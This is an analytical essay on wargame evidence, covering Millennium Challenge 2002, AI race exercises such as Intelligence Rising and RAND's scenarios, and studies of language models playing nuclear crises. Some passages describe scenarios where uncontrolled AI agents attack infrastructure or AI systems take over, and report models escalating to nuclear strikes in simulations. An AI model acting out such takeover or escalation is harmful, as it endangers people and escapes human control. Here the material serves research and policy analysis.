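Van Riper describes the rulings in his report from that August, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002). A retired naval officer with 30 years of experience in surface warfare had assessed the damage from the simulation. The umpires ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they arrived at this by working out the fewest ships the American side needed to continue. The naval officer later learned that the simulation had wrongly prevented American ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed all those hits, the Americans lost only one ship fewer, so the fault did not explain the defeat.

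The umpires continued to intervene. They had already barred the opposing force from starting major attacks between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, because the exercise had too few staff to run around the clock. They revised the night rules twice in quick succession, and the last version let American land forces, but not their opponents, start fights. On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions directly to Van Riper's forces. Zenko adds that the umpires forbade them to shoot at American transport aircraft and ordered them to put their air defences in the open. Van Riper gave up command after six days.

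Kernan refloated the ships because real troops were waiting to practise a landing and were available for only 36 hours. In his briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said that the opposing force could think freely but was "not unconstrained", since any exercise has limited time and troops. This is a fair defence of restarting, which CNA's guide allows as long as the first result still counts.

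It is a weaker defence of what the command said about the exercise. Beforehand, Kernan had promised that the opposing force could win. Afterwards, according to Zenko, senior officials claimed that the exercise had validated every major idea. A Hoover Institution archive entry for the final report includes the claim that the exercise was the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". Yet in a passage of the final report that Zenko quotes, the command conceded that it had constrained the opposing force until "the end state was scripted". Kernan was more careful in September, when he said that only two of the four main ideas were ready to go forward.

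Zenko warns that most retellings give only Van Riper's side. Van Riper already distrusted the ideas being tested and wanted to show that they were dangerous, so he had an interest in the result too. The designers also helped create his opening victory. They skipped the weeks in which the American fleet sailed to the region, so Van Riper could not lay mines or attack it on the way, but they started play with the fleet already in the Gulf, within reach of his missiles.

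The early attack is still the most informative part of the exercise, because the sponsor had hoped for a different result and the result held after a fault that had favoured the attacker was corrected. It is good evidence that such an attack was possible and that the American side was not ready for it. The later American victory shows very little, because the umpires had decided that the landing would go ahead.

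Outsiders had to wait years to check any of this. The National Security Archive (2024) asked the Pentagon in 2013 to declassify Van Riper's report and received it, with parts removed, in 2024, 21 years after the United States invaded Iraq.

### The games before Midway

People often compare Millennium Challenge with the Japanese navy's games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. According to one account, in a U.S. Naval Institute (2002) column, the umpires ruled several Japanese carriers sunk, then reversed the rulings to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. American aircraft later sank four Japanese carriers at Midway.

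This often-told story is much weaker evidence than the records of Millennium Challenge. The column appeared sixty years after the game, and the umpires' thinking is the hardest part of such a story to establish. An umpire might also have a good reason to cancel a sinking, because dice can produce freak results, as they did in Rubel's board game. The Japanese navy later lost carriers in the battle, but that does not show that the first ruling was a sound estimate of the risk. To judge that, we would need to know how the dice fell, what odds the umpires used and why they changed their minds.

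### Making the umpire's part visible

Organisers cannot remove the umpire's influence, but they can let readers see it, most simply by publishing the rules and assumptions. A reader who knows that a game set the chance of detection at 20 per cent can redo the arithmetic with another figure. If the organisers worry that players will exploit the rules, as the Prussian officers did, they can publish them after the game. The assumptions may still be wrong, but an expert on inspections could then point out, for example, that 20 per cent is too low.

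Varying the assumptions tells us more. The working group recommends testing how much the result depends on the doubtful ones. For the compute game, this means running it at several chances of detection and reporting the result for each, much as researchers do with other features in controlled experiments. The organisers should pay most attention when teams do something that the payoffs do not explain:

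| Chance of detection | Average value of cheating | More surprising result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5 | Teams comply |
| 40% | 0 | Neither |
| 60% | −5 | Teams cheat |
| 80% | −10 | Teams cheat |

If teams cheated even at 80 per cent, they would have some reason other than the expected gain, perhaps fear that a rival had already cheated. Ten games at each setting would make 40. If no team cheated in the ten games at 80 per cent, the chance of cheating at that setting could still be as high as 26 per cent. But the organisers could then say that these players kept the agreement when inspectors were very good and broke it when inspectors were poor, which is more useful than a single count of collapses.

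Rotating umpires between sessions shows whether a result depends on one person's judgement, but it shows less if the umpires all think alike, as a group of former arms inspectors might. Epstein describes a method in which panel members write down their estimates of the odds privately, reveal them at the same time, and use the median. Suppose five specialists put the chance of detection at 15, 25, 35, 55 and 70 per cent. Cheating is worth the risk at the median of 35, but not at the two higher estimates. The organisers should report the whole range, though Epstein found that disagreement among his AI panel did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

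Downes-Martin's second mistake was to make the players' decisions the main product. Players' reasons often depend less on the umpire than their decisions do. If a team writes, "We built the data centre because the inspectors missed the last one," its move depends on an earlier ruling. If it writes, "We would have built it even if they were likely to find it, because the other side is ahead of us," the organisers have learned about a motive that better inspections might not remove. Umpires should also write down their reasons, so that analysts can study them as they study the players.

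The working group would also appoint independent reviewers with the power to reject a game's assumptions, and place outside observers with each team. It expects people to object that these measures are slow and expensive. It also recommends that the sponsor play on the opposing side instead of umpiring or joining the side whose ideas are being tested, which costs almost nothing. In the compute game, the official who negotiated the limit would play the firm trying to get around it.

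## What have exercises on advanced AI shown about states and firms?

Organisers of wargames about advanced AI have mostly asked how governments and companies would behave in a race to build it. The three best-documented sets of exercises are Intelligence Rising, RAND's "Day After AGI" series and the AI Futures Project's games. Their players negotiated and broke treaties, attacked rivals, and decided whether to work with a government they distrusted. None of these exercises tested a thirty-year limit on training compute, but such a limit would have to survive the same choices.

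### Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried Intelligence Rising as a free-form role-play in 2017, and it was given written rules in 2019. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

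A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research capacity among projects on a chart of future AI technologies. The teams choose at the same time and may keep their choices secret. The facilitator then uses dice and each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power to decide what happens. The chart ends in what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

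Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that firms almost always raced when their research was public. The firms told governments that safety mattered, but left safety research until the end or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Companies usually sided with their own governments. The two Chinese teams often spent most of their turns at one table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. American firms more often hid their actions from their government. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, and when they did, someone often cheated. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the one about to deploy.

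The three facilitators had filled in a form describing the game after only 17 of the 43 sessions. Before the study, a colleague gave each of them their own forms to reread. Each then answered three broad questions in writing, alone, before they sorted the answers together. This reduced the risk that one person's memory would shape the others', but they had already been exchanging lessons for years. They also give few counts, so readers can't turn "quite a few games" into a rate or work out how many treaties there were for teams to break.

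Some of the patterns follow directly from the rules. The facilitators found that China could nationalise its AI companies more easily than the United States could, but they might demand extra dice rolls from an American team that tried it, to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges. The designers also observed that governments were slow, but they had set up the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early.

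The safety rolls have a similar effect. Each team that deploys the most advanced AI rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending. If each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 70 per cent with one deployment, 49 per cent with two and 34 per cent with three. Races would therefore end badly more often than monopolies. The same may be true of real AI systems, but in the game it follows from the rules, whatever the players do.

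Other patterns depend on players' beliefs about countries other than their own. Teams playing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safety research. The facilitators describe China as steadier than the United States, and over the years they became more willing to accept China building the most advanced AI first, provided that an agreement protects the independence of Western states. But 34 of the 43 games took place in Europe or the United States, eight took place online and one was in Singapore. The facilitators say many players were much more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. The pattern is therefore better evidence of what educated Europeans and Americans expect of the Chinese government than of what it would do.

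American elections raise the same difficulty. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between states and ended agreements. The size of the effect varied with how players portrayed the new president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that a new government in Washington can strongly affect the race, and that this was already happening. He may be right, but one match between the games and events, noticed after the election, cannot show that players portrayed Republican presidents accurately.

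The game's design probably biases it towards racing and failure. Teams win by getting ahead, and one of the designers' two stated purposes was to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The designers made AI progress faster than they expected so that players would feel how fast it might go. They now think the faster pace was closer to the truth, but they chose it themselves, so its accuracy isn't evidence that the players behaved like governments. In 2023 they added a "policy tree", which gave teams ideas for governing AI, but they excluded games that used it from the study. Teams with ready-made options for regulation might have cooperated more.

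The players' own views probably pushed the other way. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. This is why every team's refusal to delay deployment, described earlier, is among the most informative results.

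A second useful result is that teams said they attacked the leader because they feared that whoever won would impose its values on everyone else. They started conflicts even when the leader had worked hard on safety. The facilitators concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that protects each government's independence, whoever builds the most advanced AI first. This conclusion does not depend on how often the attacks happened. A compute limit restricts how fast each side may build, but not what the leader may do to the others if the limit fails. Its drafters could add a guarantee of independence, although the facilitators admit they do not know what would stop a state that had already won from breaking it.

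Records from these exercises might also help show whether treaties with stronger verification last longer. When teams sign a treaty, the facilitator tells each one how easy it would be to cheat, based on how much effort the parties have put into verification. The facilitators could have compared how long treaties lasted at each level of verification, but they would still have had to check that players were responding to the inspections and not to the facilitator's hint that cheating was possible.

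### Attacking the leader

One state may also sabotage another's AI project, for example by hacking into its data centres. Root (2026) examines this in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a formal model with no human players. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Root starts by treating the United States and China as two sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. In the model, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other.

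To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side then scores more by sabotaging, whether its rival cooperates (5 rather than 3) or sabotages (1 rather than 0).

The result can change if the two sides meet repeatedly. Suppose that each stops cooperating for good once the other has sabotaged it, and that *c* is the chance of another round after each one. Cooperation is then worthwhile if

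3 / (1 − *c*) ≥ 5 + *c* / (1 − *c*), which means *c* ≥ 0.5.

Whether two governments would sabotage each other therefore depends partly on whether they expect to keep dealing with each other. A government that thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the others for good is, in effect, playing the last round. Root's initial model has only one round, and Intelligence Rising ends when someone deploys the most advanced AI. Both the model and the game's players produced attacks on a rival, but this is weak evidence that governments would do the same, because both exercises left out the later dealings that might have restrained the attacker.

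### One government at the table

In RAND's exercises, all the players were on one side. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs from the spring of 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the national security adviser. The exercise took two hours and required no preparation.

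In the first of two turns, a cyberattack struck vehicles, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread around the world.

Nobody played China, any other government or an AI company, but China still dominated the players' choices. If China had launched the attack, players wanted a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If AI agents had launched it, players wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could do both.

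The exercise provides no evidence about how often a state would defect, because it contained no agreement to break and the organisers had scripted the attack. A game with only one government team could provide some. Schneider and colleagues' cyber game had no rival team either, and it still provided evidence about the use of weapons. For example, the team could receive satellite photographs of a suspicious power line in a rival state and decide whether to stay in a compute agreement. The organisers would learn how a government might respond to a suspected breach, including whether it would cheat in turn.

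Players in an exercise where nobody plays the rival would not learn how it would react. If the American team put its forces on alert while it investigated, for example, a real rival might take this as preparation for an attack, but in the exercise the alert would have no consequences. Robot Insurgency had this weakness, because a group that wrongly blamed China in the first turn just heard the true explanation in the second. Green and Armstrong's experiments suggest that role-play improves most on guessing in situations like this, where each side reacts to the other.

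The format probably makes the United States look unprepared. The researchers set out to identify capabilities and plans that the government lacked, and their second turn began with AI agents already inside much of the world's infrastructure. They also sought out officials who had worked on AI or expressed an interest in it, who may take the idea of an uncontrolled AI system more seriously than a typical cabinet would. Girven says the aim of the series is "not prediction but preparedness", and a list of missing capabilities helps with preparedness even if the crisis is unlikely.

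The disagreement over whom to blame is more informative, because the players all had the same information and still favoured incompatible responses. Inspectors enforcing the compute limit might find a forbidden training run without knowing whether a government, a firm or an AI system had started it, and players would probably disagree about how to respond to that too. An agreement might therefore need a procedure for establishing who was responsible for a breach as well as for detecting it.

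*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which China starts a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players who saw falling behind China as the main danger wanted to obstruct China's programme or speed up American research. Those more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players were also more aggressive if they thought the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage.

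The organisers wrote the race into the scenario, so these runs cannot show whether China or the United States would start one. But players facing the same race reached different conclusions, partly because they held different beliefs about AGI. By the earlier formula, the chance of discovery needed to deter cheating rises with the expected gain. Suppose a government would lose 20 if inspectors caught it cheating. If it expected a temporary advantage worth 20, it would be deterred if it thought the chance of discovery was above 50 per cent, but for a permanent advantage worth 180 that chance would have to be above 90 per cent. Inspections that deter one president might therefore not deter the next, even with the same agreement and technology.

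*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Because the scenario assumes this race, the exercises show only what officials would want once it had begun. The players' first priority was better surveillance to detect new diseases early. They also debated whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

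These three reports cover 20 runs, while RAND has run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. The researchers plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with changes such as giving players a way to trace the attack quickly. If they gave this ability to a random half of the groups and changed nothing else, they could test whether faster attribution made players more willing to cooperate with China. They made small changes to the scenario over the first four runs, which makes those runs harder to compare.

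### Assigning a government its motives

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, runs exercises in which participants play the United States, China, AI companies, safety campaigners, Europe and the AI systems themselves. One participant has described playing two versions, and in each the organisers had changed one government's motives.

In the first version, the American government was much more competent and worried about losing control of AI than the participant expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent and worried government, and it also regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The other human players acted as they thought their real counterparts would. China could not get a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

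The participant attributes the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so it could expect to win a race. If it offered China a share of the benefits, China had strong reason to accept. When China made the proposal, it had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and not worried. Even trading partners such as Brazil would not support China because they feared the United States.

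A simple calculation shows how much the assigned motives matter. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, China has a 20 per cent chance, and racing ends in a takeover by AI systems with probability *t*. If winning is worth 1, and losing or being overthrown by AI is worth 0, then racing is worth 0.8 × (1 − *t*) to the United States and 0.2 × (1 − *t*) to China. A pause that divides the benefits equally is worth 0.5 to each. China therefore prefers the pause at any value of *t*, but the United States prefers it only if it believes *t* is above 37.5 per cent.

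An organiser who tells the American team to be very worried in effect sets *t* at, say, 50 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.4 to the United States, so it agrees to the pause. An American team that puts *t* at 10 per cent values racing at 0.72 and refuses to pause, no matter how worried China is.

The calculation also suggests that China's position was not necessarily hopeless. If *t* is 10 per cent, both countries do better under an agreement that gives the United States 75 per cent of the benefits and China 25 per cent than they do by racing. China gets 0.25 instead of 0.18, and the United States gets 0.75 instead of 0.72. The American gain is so small that a slight doubt about whether China would comply would remove it. Another participant thought that China could have pressed for a deal earlier and more boldly. The story began about nine months before the arrival of AI systems far more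 capable than people, which left little time to bargain.

Two runs cannot show that the change of motives caused the different endings. The player acting as the AI systems also drew the systems' goals from a range that included harmless ones, so an unlucky draw might have contributed to the second result. Under a confidentiality rule, the participant did not say who played which part. The first version shows only what might follow if the American government were worried and competent, which the participant thinks unlikely. As with Bloomfield's opening scenes, estimating the chance of such a government requires other evidence.

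The two versions are therefore biased in opposite directions. The first favours an agreement because it gives the strongest country a reason to want one, while the second makes agreement difficult by giving that reason only to the weaker country. These biases don't undermine the argument about bargaining power, which depends on the countries' relative strength and which readers can check without the game. That argument implies that the compute limit would be most fragile if the leading country stopped believing in the danger.

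In the second run, missiles destroyed many data centres, after which Taiwan's chip factories mattered even more. If the world's computers represent 40 months of chip production, one month's output is 2.5 per cent of the stock. If missiles destroy three-quarters of that stock, one month's output is 10 per cent of what is left. A state that bombed its rival's data centres over a breach of the compute limit might therefore increase the value of every chip that inspectors had failed to count.

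Sentient Futures adapted the exercise to explore whether campaigns for animals would still work as AI advanced. Its *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a game in Warsaw in September 2025, set in 2029, in which 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played four rounds in three hours. In the game, the United States and China signed a pause on AI development that soon collapsed, and by the last round they were close to a world war. An earlier version with the same theme had also ended in conflict between the two countries.

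The players had come to discuss animals, so they had no obvious wish for the game to turn into a story about great powers. But the game was built around an AI race, and two runs that share a design are not independent evidence that pauses fail. Sentient Futures says that the outcome is not a prediction, and that in future it would require more of the players' actions to concern animals.

The game also suggests a possible weakness in any plan that relies on a company's staff to prevent a breach of the compute limit. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming, and the strike briefly worked. Once the game's organisers announced that American companies had built AGI, the company could replace the strikers, and the government ordered it to dismiss them. Engineers who refused to work on a secret training run might lose their influence in the same way.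 The organisers chose when AGI arrived, so the game is not evidence of how soon this might happen.

### Who takes part

| Exercise | Runs | Players | Sides with players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Mainly people working in AI, training to do so or studying | United States, China, technology companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts | United States only |
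| AI Futures Project | 2 | Identities confidential | United States, China, Europe, AI companies, campaigners, AI systems |
| AGI × Animals | 2 | 19 animal-movement leaders in the Warsaw game | Governments, AI and food companies, campaigners, funders, media |

Officials took part mainly in the exercises that had no opponent. In Robot Insurgency, one of these exercises, 11 of the 17 officials played in the same run, while another run had only one official among 12 players. The run with 11 officials is the best evidence of what officials would say, but it is a single game. Intelligence Rising usually had opponents, but its organisers list no sessions for government bodies. Their clients were mainly universities, student groups, training courses, think tanks and charities.

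There is even less evidence about firms. Only four Intelligence Rising games were for AI companies, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether any of the players ran a company. Most of the other evidence about how a company would behave comes from people who study companies, want to work for them or worry about them. These players may exaggerate how readily an executive would cut corners on safety, and may miss the ordinary reasons for doing so, such as a promise to investors or the departure of an important engineer.

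The facilitators of Intelligence Rising would like other teams to run similar games in other parts of the world. A useful first step would be to have Chinese and American players each play both governments in the same scenario. If Chinese players also portrayed their government as careful about safety and quick to cooperate, the pattern in the 43 games would be more credible. If each group instead portrayed its own country as the careful one, the pattern would mostly reflect who the players were.

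## Can language models stand in for human decision-makers?

Human players are slow and expensive, so few organisers could run the hundreds of quiet games needed to strongly support the compute limit. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play every side of a game without a break and write down a reason for each move. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expect language models to complete hundreds of runs in hours, while human players would complete dozens over months. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons.

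It is harder to say whose behaviour such games sample. A language model learns from an enormous collection of text, and its developer then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. When a model plays a head of government in the compute game, its moves are neither those of any head of government nor those of a random sample of the people who wrote the text.

### Many runs of one model

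Running more games measures a model's behaviour more precisely but doesn't narrow the gap between the model and real governments. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Suppose real governments would break the compute limit in 20 per cent of games, and a model playing them breaks it in 35 per cent. After 20 games the organisers would have an estimate of about 35 per cent, give or take 21 points, a range that includes the true 20 per cent. After 1,000 games the margin would shrink to 3 points, and the range would exclude the true figure.

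The earlier correction for games that resemble each other supports the same warning. Under it, any number of games by one model counts as at most 1/ρ independent games. If ρ were 0.2, a value invented for illustration, 1,000 games by one model would count as about five games by five unrelated decision-makers. Eight models would raise this to about 40, but only if they differed from each other as much as unrelated people do. They may not, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

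### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Two papers from 2024 started the current debate. Jacquelyn Schneider, who ran the cyber game described earlier, worked on both. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had models play invented nations and found that most of them escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave models and national security experts a US–China crisis scenario without nuclear options. They concluded that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts' and could change significantly when the scenario changed.

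The best-known study since then is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a preprint by a strategist at King's College London. It set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose their actions simultaneously. The action could differ from the announcement. The models chose from a 30-step ladder running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and saw only verbal descriptions of the steps.

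Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, in about 7 per cent of choices.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the circumstances. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline (17 per cent), and in all eight of its appearances in games that ended on a fixed turn. Two of the six appearances were the two sides of a single game it played against itself. If deadlines made no difference and the appearances were independent, a split this uneven would occur about three times in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

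Writers attach the study's most quoted figure, 95 per cent, to different things. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21), and that at least one side did so in every game. Payne also reports that at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, mistakenly give 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but correctly give the same figure for tactical use. The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear signal.

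Even the figure for tactical use may be too high. Payne counts every step from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher steps are only threats. One is to target major cities and demand surrender, and the other is to prepare a strategic strike as a final warning. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat and neither side had crossed the nuclear threshold. If these were three different games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon later, the true share would be 17 of 21 games, or 81 per cent. That would still be far above the rate among the human players in the Cold War games.

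### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright once it was five points ahead. Under these rules a concession could only lose ground, and neither side could win by keeping the peace. The rules of the RAND mathematicians' game had a similar effect. The models' lack of concessions is therefore weak evidence that they would never concede in a crisis with different incentives.

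The deadlines also came with other instructions. In one of the four deadline scenarios, the prompt stated that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, it stated that defeat would destroy the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the study cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario. The case that best isolates the deadline is a contest over mineral deposits, in which whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15, reasoned that there was no later turn in which to recover, and ordered a limited nuclear strike. Human players face the same last-turn temptation, but real governments rarely know that a dispute will end for good on a particular day.

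Payne's simulation included random accidents that, with a small probability, replaced a nuclear-level action with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower-level action it had chosen. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

League and Dawson found much less escalation in their own game. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The models set their own aims and could make any move they could describe. In the first version, the states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, which led to nuclear use.

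They ran each version only a few times and say their results cannot identify the cause. Their game, unlike Payne's, left goals open and allowed free moves, so either difference could explain the restraint in the first two versions. They propose varying the two separately, with one fixed model and one scenario, in a few hundred runs. With 300 runs, split evenly between games with and without an assigned goal, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 16 percentage points in nuclear use. Models are easy to run repeatedly, which suits this experiment because its question is about the model itself.

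A similar result would mean that an organiser who gives a model playing a firm the goal of "staying ahead of its rivals" has largely decided whether the firm will break the compute limit. It would not prove that models differ from people, because in the Taiwan games, human commanders whose task was to win an invasion also asked for nuclear weapons when it was failing.

### One model, several answers

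GPT-5.2 took part in two other studies of nuclear decisions, and its behaviour depended heavily on what the researchers asked:

| Study | Task | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through up to 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state through up to 12, 15 or 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a described crisis | Under 2% of answers |
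| Touchent | Choose the last move against a state that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The third row comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. Experts wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. The researchers ran every version of each scenario five times on each of eight models, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers, although nuclear threats were much more common.

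Part of the gap between the rows arises because Payne counts whole games, which give a player many chances to use a weapon. A player with a 2 per cent chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 20 per cent of games lasting 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games. That is still far from every game, so most of the difference must come from the rules, the goals and the wording.

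Jensen and colleagues also found that a model's answers were often inconsistent. When they asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how even that model behaves. The researchers collected no human answers, so it is unclear whether experts would be more consistent.

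Models' advice also changes with the state they are advising. In otherwise identical scenarios, the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in an average of 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, since states do have different nuclear policies. In the compute game, a model playing China might likewise act on China's real policies, on foreign commentary about China, or on a mixture that nobody can separate. The same doubt applied to the mostly Western players of Intelligence Rising, but organisers could at least ask them where their ideas came from.

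Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language instead. In a fictional contest over a resource, a model advised the only nuclear-armed state on its final move. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. When the state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When the state would otherwise lose, it was 97 per cent in English and 90 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language.

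Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the model's reasoning mattered. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason in English also had an unplanned effect, more than doubling the launch rate from the 40 per cent seen with the English prompt alone. An organiser who added a line like that to the compute game, perhaps to get fuller notes, could change the result without noticing.

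### Evidence about models or about people?

Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, and Reddie, who helped to run the SIGNAL experiments, think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, so a game between models yields data about models. They add that an analyst cannot debrief a model to find out why it acted as it did, as organisers do with people. A model will give reasons if asked, but nobody can be sure that those reasons produced the move.

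One proposed explanation for the escalation is that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which discusses threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. A model playing a president would also imitate the president's speeches, and governments' public statements exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, whose records seldom reach a training set.

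Touchent's results partly support this explanation, because changing the language a model reasons in presumably changes which texts it draws on. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings plays a part, but could not inspect any model's training data. The other results fit the explanation less well. If the strategic literature alone made models escalate, they should also have escalated in League and Dawson's first two versions and in the benchmark. Perhaps the texts supply the moves a model considers, and the goals and rules determine which it makes.

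League and Dawson accept that games between models reveal little about how people would fight, but they want to keep calling them wargames. They expect people to make future decisions with AI systems, whose advice wargames will then also have to study. That is a reasonable case for studying models as advisers, but it does not make a model a good substitute for the official who receives the advice. The systems advising governments on a compute limit in the 2040s will also differ from today's models.

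Games set in the past give reason for caution about using language models in games set in the future. In a series of Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. It was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. In a game set in the 2040s, a model could similarly repeat essays and stories about AI treaties. If it was trained on many accounts of a treaty collapsing, it may reproduce the collapse. Its training data may even include the scenario under test. Organisers can ask human players what they have read, but a model's answer to the same question would be unreliable.

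### Checking models against human games

Researchers can best answer Panda and Reddie by having people and models play the same game and measuring the difference. Payne, whose results prompted their essay, agrees that simulations with models are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with groups of students in four training simulations at American universities. Three were about international crises, in the Middle East, over Taiwan and in the Arctic, and one was about a wildfire in the United States. Each group played one country or organisation and chose economic, security and political actions from short lists. The models received the same briefings and lists. In the first round, they picked the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the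 time, depending on the model. In the second round, the range fell to 16 to 33 per cent. Each list had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

The fall in agreement between the first and second rounds may be smaller than it looks, because the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round and so raised only the first-round figures. Only one group of students played each role in each simulation, so nobody knows how often a second group would have matched the first. If two groups of students agreed only 40 per cent of the time, a model that matched a group 40 per cent of the time would be as good a stand-in as another group. The models and the students did both choose more severe actions in the second round.

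Models and people agreed least in the Arctic simulation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) cites that result in presenting its own Arctic simulation as a demanding test for models. In it, eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Prompts that presented American coercion as a real possibility raised the share of hostile moves from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent. With prompts that stressed international law instead, the share was 10.9 per cent. These figures suggest that the models may well be reacting to the wording, but their low agreement with people on Arctic questions is a reason not to expect governments to react the same way.

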